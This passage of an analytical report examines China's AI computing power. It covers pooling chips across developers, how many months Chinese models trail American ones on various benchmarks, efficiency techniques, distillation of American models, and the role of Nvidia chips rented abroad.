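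Other Chinese chips could take over some of the work that Ascends do now. ChinaTalk's count includes about 1.2 million chips from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other designers, with a combined rated speed equal to that of around 200,000 H100s. Tech Buzz China suggests using them for experiments, fine-tuning and serving customers, to free large clusters of identical Ascends for the main run.

In 2022, Beijing launched the National Unified Computing Power Network to share computing power across the country, much as a grid shares electricity. The plan called for 60% of the capacity to be in designated hubs. Such a network can send separate jobs to wherever chips are free, but that does little for one large training run. Tech Buzz China describes similar software from SenseTime and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that assigns separate jobs to different makes of chip, but finds little public evidence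 of anyone training one model across several makes.

Officials have also reportedly told laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference while considering whether to allow H200s for advanced research, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. That would reserve the best chips for training. But Beijing then withheld approval for the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which were probably the quickest way to build a very large Chinese cluster. At least in that case, it seems to have cared more about creating demand for Chinese chips than about building such a cluster.

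Harithas warns that China could hide a large cluster at an industrial site that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, and that Americans might discover it only a year or two later. Satellite searches could miss such a site. But a secret cluster of 400,000 GB300-equivalents would take a large share of China's total chip supply away from companies that would notice the shortage.

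### What stands in the way?

Chinese developers have few idle chips to share. There were more in early 2025, when many companies that had rushed to build models in 2023 had stopped training new ones. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained* describes "fake" clusters of 10,000 chips from that period and a debate over whether China needed more public cloud computing and fewer private clusters. The government could have gathered chips then with little disruption. By November 2026, Kok and colleagues were reporting that SMIC was using 98% of its capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the newest chips.

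Delays matter because the size of the largest American site has been doubling every seven months. At that pace, it would more than triple during a one-year wait for chips. A Chinese cluster that would have been a tenth the size of the largest American site when the developer ordered the chips would be about a thirtieth the size when they arrived.

The companies are also rivals. A company that lent its chips for a rival's 90-day run would have to delay its own research and might get nothing in return unless the state forced the rival to share the model. Harithas also acknowledges that China might concentrate its resources in the wrong places. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train R2 on Ascends, and a similar failure on a national cluster would waste months of computing time on most of the country's best chips.

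Developers also need chips to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference and half for research and training. If Seed did the same, it would have about 175,000 B300-equivalents for all of its research and training. Chinese companies may be able to spare a larger share, because Chinese businesses use AI less heavily than American ones, according to ChinaTalk's demand-side article. But ByteDance and Alibaba, which have the most chips, run services that depend on them and would lose revenue if they turned those chips over to a national project.

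Chips rented abroad would be especially hard to pool. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs because of delays in sending data to and from China. Those delays don't seem to be a serious obstacle for a run within one foreign site, because the chips exchange gradients only with each other. Combining several foreign sites would be harder, and their owners would need US licences. A ChinaTalk reader suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger barrier.

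### How much would pooling help?

Pooling is the first objection that Parrack considers to the argument that America's lead in total computing power makes it safe to slow down. China might combine its chips for one project while American chips remained divided among competing companies. Parrack calculates that if China put half of its computing power into research, the United States could match that and have 17 times as much as China left for everything else:

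(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 17

This assumes that the United States needs to match the Chinese project only once. If five American rivals each had to match it, they would use 2.5 units instead of 0.5, and the ratio would fall to 13. The United States would still have far more computing power left over, but each American company would have to give up a much larger share of its own.

Parrack also estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't do everything in parallel. The speedup is roughly the square root of the increase in computing power. If the same rule holds for Chinese developers, combining all five would make research 2.2 times as fast as at the average developer. Research would be more than four times as fast for DeepSeek, but only 1.4 times as fast for Seed, which would contribute over half the chips.

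## How much does less computing power set Chinese models back?

The average leading Chinese developer has about a tenth of the computing power of its American counterpart, yet the best Chinese models trail American ones by only months. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available American model on December 3.

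Measured in time, the gap in computing power is about two years. The average leading Chinese developer has less at the end of 2026 than OpenAI probably had at the end of 2024. The pace of construction gives nearly the same answer. If computing power doubles every seven months, as it has at the largest American site, it takes almost two years to grow tenfold:

7 months × log₂(10) ≈ 23 months

If capability depended only on computing power, Chinese models would be about that far behind. Something else must make up for more than a year of that gap.

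### How far behind are the models?

Raschka compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with proprietary ones on a combined score called the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The lag is the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open model's score. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. By this method, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so it was 93 days on December 3. Moonshot had started selling access on October 23, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Counting from then, the initial lag was 52 days.

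Most other measures give longer lags. The table adds results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It also adds results from two reports by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

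| Measured by | Date | Model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Dec 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Oct 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Jul 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models since January | General | 4 months |
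| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4-Pro about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and included some with unpublished questions, which developers can't train on, even by accident. On a public set of competition maths problems, V4-Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 100%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones.

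CAISI combines its tests with a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit this formula:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a given task by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4-Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a large difference in capability. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that K3, the July model on which K3.1 Pro is based, was about six months behind. That was a shorter lag than before, but thezvi wrote that "the months are denser now," meaning that models improve more in each month.

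The lag also varies by skill. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that AISI found a somewhat longer lag on many-step simulated cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models at this kind of work. K3.1 Pro would be harder to judge because, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

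Analysts also calculate the lag in different ways. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each side's models and measure the distance between the lines. One unusually good release then has little effect on the result, but a real change in the trend also takes longer to show up.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, so the true lag depends on which side holds its models back for longer. Most comparisons also leave out released Chinese models that can't be downloaded, which could make the lag look longer than it is.

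Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned on November 27 that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. A nine-month lag would be barely longer than the lag in May by CAISI's measure, but three times the current lag by Raschka's.

### Do Chinese developers use computation more efficiently?

Kimi K3's mixture-of-experts design uses only about a 27th of the model's parameters for each token, which reduces the computing power a very large model needs. But this explains little about how Chinese developers compete with less computing power, because American developers use the same design. Reflection AI's Beam, for example, uses a 21st of its parameters for each token.

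Some of K3's other features are newer. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, lists a new optimizer, a new way of passing information between layers, a revised expert design and a form of linear attention, which K3 combines with ordinary attention. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work per token doesn't grow with the length of the text as it does in ordinary attention. Moonshot says original design work like this is the main reason K3 is so much better than its earlier models. The company has an interest in saying so because the alternative explanation is that it copied American models. 佘 doesn't report how much computation the changes saved.

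Z.ai makes a similar claim about GLM-5.4, which it released in late November. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion parameters. A model with fewer parameters needs less memory, which helps on Chinese chips, but it doesn't necessarily need less computation.

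Chinese developers don't always economize on training. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that recent open-weight models had trained on 20 times as much text per parameter as the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling laws recommend for the best use of training computation. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 went further:

35 trillion tokens ÷ 48 billion active parameters ≈ 730 tokens per parameter

The Chinchilla paper recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, though it derived that figure for models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design. Training a smaller model for longer uses more computation than necessary to reach a given level of ability, but the finished model needs less computation to run. This can benefit a developer with many users and few chips.

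CAISI's cost comparison fits this. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Across the seven, V4-Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. However, CAISI compared prices rather than the developers' own costs, and DeepSeek may be accepting lower profits.

### How much do they learn from American laboratories?

Following other developers takes less computing power than leading. The final training run may take only a fifth of the computation used to develop a model, so a developer that already knew which methods worked could skip the experiments and use only about that much. A tenfold disadvantage would then shrink to a twofold one. No developer can save that much, because published papers leave out important details and every new design needs some testing. But even half of that saving would explain much of why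 Chinese models are closer to the leading models than their computing power suggests.

Papers are only one way for methods to spread. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also list researchers returning to China, espionage, purchases of ready-made reinforcement learning tasks, and Chinese engineers' use of American models in their own work. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may matter a great deal and American companies can do something about it.

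Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that mention distillation. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it many times.

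In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, that would be 46 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the text LongCat-2.0 trained on. That is far too little to replace pre-training but a lot for post-training, where a few thousand good examples can make a difference.

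A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Decoder argues that K3's poor cybersecurity results support the distillation allegations. This would make sense if American models refuse to write exploits, because a model trained on their outputs would then learn little about writing them. But GLM-5.2 showed the opposite pattern in CAISI's tests, lagging by about four months in cybersecurity and six months overall.

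A recent crackdown on distillation offers better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to distil, and a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that this slowed the company's work. Moonshot has since turned to models from Google and Meta. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters, partly because of the new safeguards. 佘 points out that from late July until K3.1 Pro came out in late October, Chinese developers released only smaller, faster models while American companies released several flagships.

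K3.1 Pro suggests that a developer can make progress with less distillation, since Moonshot improved its model despite the safeguards. 佘 goes too far in seeing this as proof that Chinese developers don't depend on distillation. K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3, which Moonshot pre-trained before the safeguards got stricter, and Moonshot could still use any answers it had already collected. The delays also suggest that distillation saves months of work.

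### Do Nvidia chips abroad explain it?

Moonshot trained K3 with a lot of American hardware. The White House says the company used banned American chips in Thailand, according to a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3's development.

Rented chips abroad help explain how a company without its own large clusters could train such a model. They do less to explain why Chinese models lag by so little, because estimates that count computing power by who uses it already include rented chips. Chips abroad or smuggled chips would account for the short lag only if there were many more of them than analysts think. If SemiAnalysis is right that over 1.5 GW of smuggled chips have reached China, the true disadvantage is smaller than tenfold, at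 least for the developers that have them.

### Do larger runs bring less and less?

Fortune (2026) reported that K3's release in July 2026 rattled investors because it challenged the idea that American companies could stay ahead by spending more on computing power. There are good technical grounds to doubt that idea, since each further improvement of similar size tends to take ten times as much training computation as the one before. A developer with a tenth of the computation is therefore one such improvement behind, and better methods can make up for that.

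K3 seems to be an example. It is a better model than Grok-3, which had passed 10^26 FLOP 17 months earlier. If Moonshot trained K3 on as much text as LongCat-2.0, its pre-training took about a fifth of that compute.

Having many chips also doesn't guarantee a good model. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December. Amazon spends more on data centres than any Chinese company, yet Ergo was 175 days behind the proprietary frontier when it came out, nearly three times K3.1 Pro's lag at release. However, Amazon rents many of its chips to others, including Anthropic, so its spending overstates the computing power its own researchers have.

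But a small improvement can matter a great deal in long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 13% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 37% of the time. This may be why the lag is longer on AISI's multi-step cyberattacks. If customers increasingly pay for models that work alone for hours, the last tenfold increase in computation could be worth much more than you would guess from a benchmark of short questions.

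### Why might the gap grow?

Chinese developers mostly say that a lack of computing power is holding them back. DeepSeek's founder and Tencent's president have both said so, though ByteDance's co-founder put more emphasis on a lack of training data. These companies have reasons to blame Washington for delays, but the technical reports from DeepSeek and Meituan describe hardware limits that their engineers had to work around.

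Gradient Flow argues that a chip shortage holds developers back mainly by slowing their experiments, because much of a model's improvement comes from repeated trial and error. It also argues that relying on distillation limits how good a model can become, and it finds that the US has a large lead in coding agents that doesn't seem to be shrinking.

Reinforcement learning makes computing power more important. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro got substantially more reinforcement learning than K3. Artificial Analysis, which publishes the benchmark scores Raschka used, calculated that K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3 on its main index. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve an existing model a lot, but it takes chips, and American developers can use several times as many.

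The November rule on rented chips could quickly slow the most exposed companies. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, but people familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. If K3.1 Pro were still the best open model in mid-July, its lag by Raschka's method would be more than ten months. Another Chinese developer could shorten the lag by releasing a better model first.

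Chinese developers also have fewer chips for serving users, so they have less revenue to spend on the next model. Moonshot charges as much for K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol, which may be because it is short of chips or because it is confident in the model. Publishing a model's weights lets other companies run it on their own chips, which spreads its use but doesn't necessarily earn the developer anything.

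Parrack argues that computing power will matter more as AI systems take over AI research. More chips can then run more artificial researchers as well as more experiments. If an American laboratory's advantage makes its research 1.9 times as fast, as Parrack estimates, and neither side learns from the other, the Chinese lag grows by almost half a month every month:

yearly growth in lag = 12 months × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 5.7 months

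The lag hasn't grown nearly that fast so far. AISI's measure fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Epoch AI's general measure rose only from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Either AI systems weren't yet doing enough of the research for the effect to show, or Chinese developers were learning from American ones quickly enough to offset it. Parrack concedes that distillation or theft could eliminate much of the American lead overnight.

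Parrack also argues that even if Chinese and American models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many of them at once in its economy or armed forces.

### Why might it stay small?

The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. Some of those gains come from distilling larger models, but many come from better methods and data, which spread to every developer. A company with a tenth as many chips as its American rivals can therefore match today's best American models before long, even if its supply of chips barely grows.

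Scarcity also gives Chinese engineers a stronger reason to find ways to use less computing power. K3's linear attention and GLM-5.4's small size both reduce the hardware needed. American developers have less reason to develop such techniques first, though they can adopt them once they are published. When efficiency gains spread in both directions, everyone benefits, but the side with more chips gains more usable computing power.

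The lag could also shrink if American companies slow down. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Some American AI leaders have called for deliberately slowing development. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that what matters is therefore how much of Chinese developers' progress would continue if American progress slowed. Chinese developers would still make progress through Chinese chips, talent and data, but their progress from copying American models would slow too.

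### Which releases would favour each view?

GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will be more informative than another update to an existing model, because they should show whether Chinese developers can still pre-train large new models. If both come out by early 2027 and are no more than about six months behind US models on private tests, the case for a growing gap will look weak. It will look much stronger if they slip to mid-2027, if Chinese developers release mostly small models and updates in the meantime, or if the new models do well on public benchmarks but fall further behind on long tasks.

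Comparing Moonshot and Z.ai could also help separate the causes of delay. Safeguards against distillation have slowed both companies, but Moonshot trains on rented chips abroad, whereas Z.ai has its own partly operational data centre with Chinese chips. If Moonshot falls much further behind schedule than Z.ai, lost access to Nvidia chips is the more likely reason. If both are equally late, the safeguards probably mattered more. Moonshot is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, so if K4 arrives on time, that might only mean the company found other chips.
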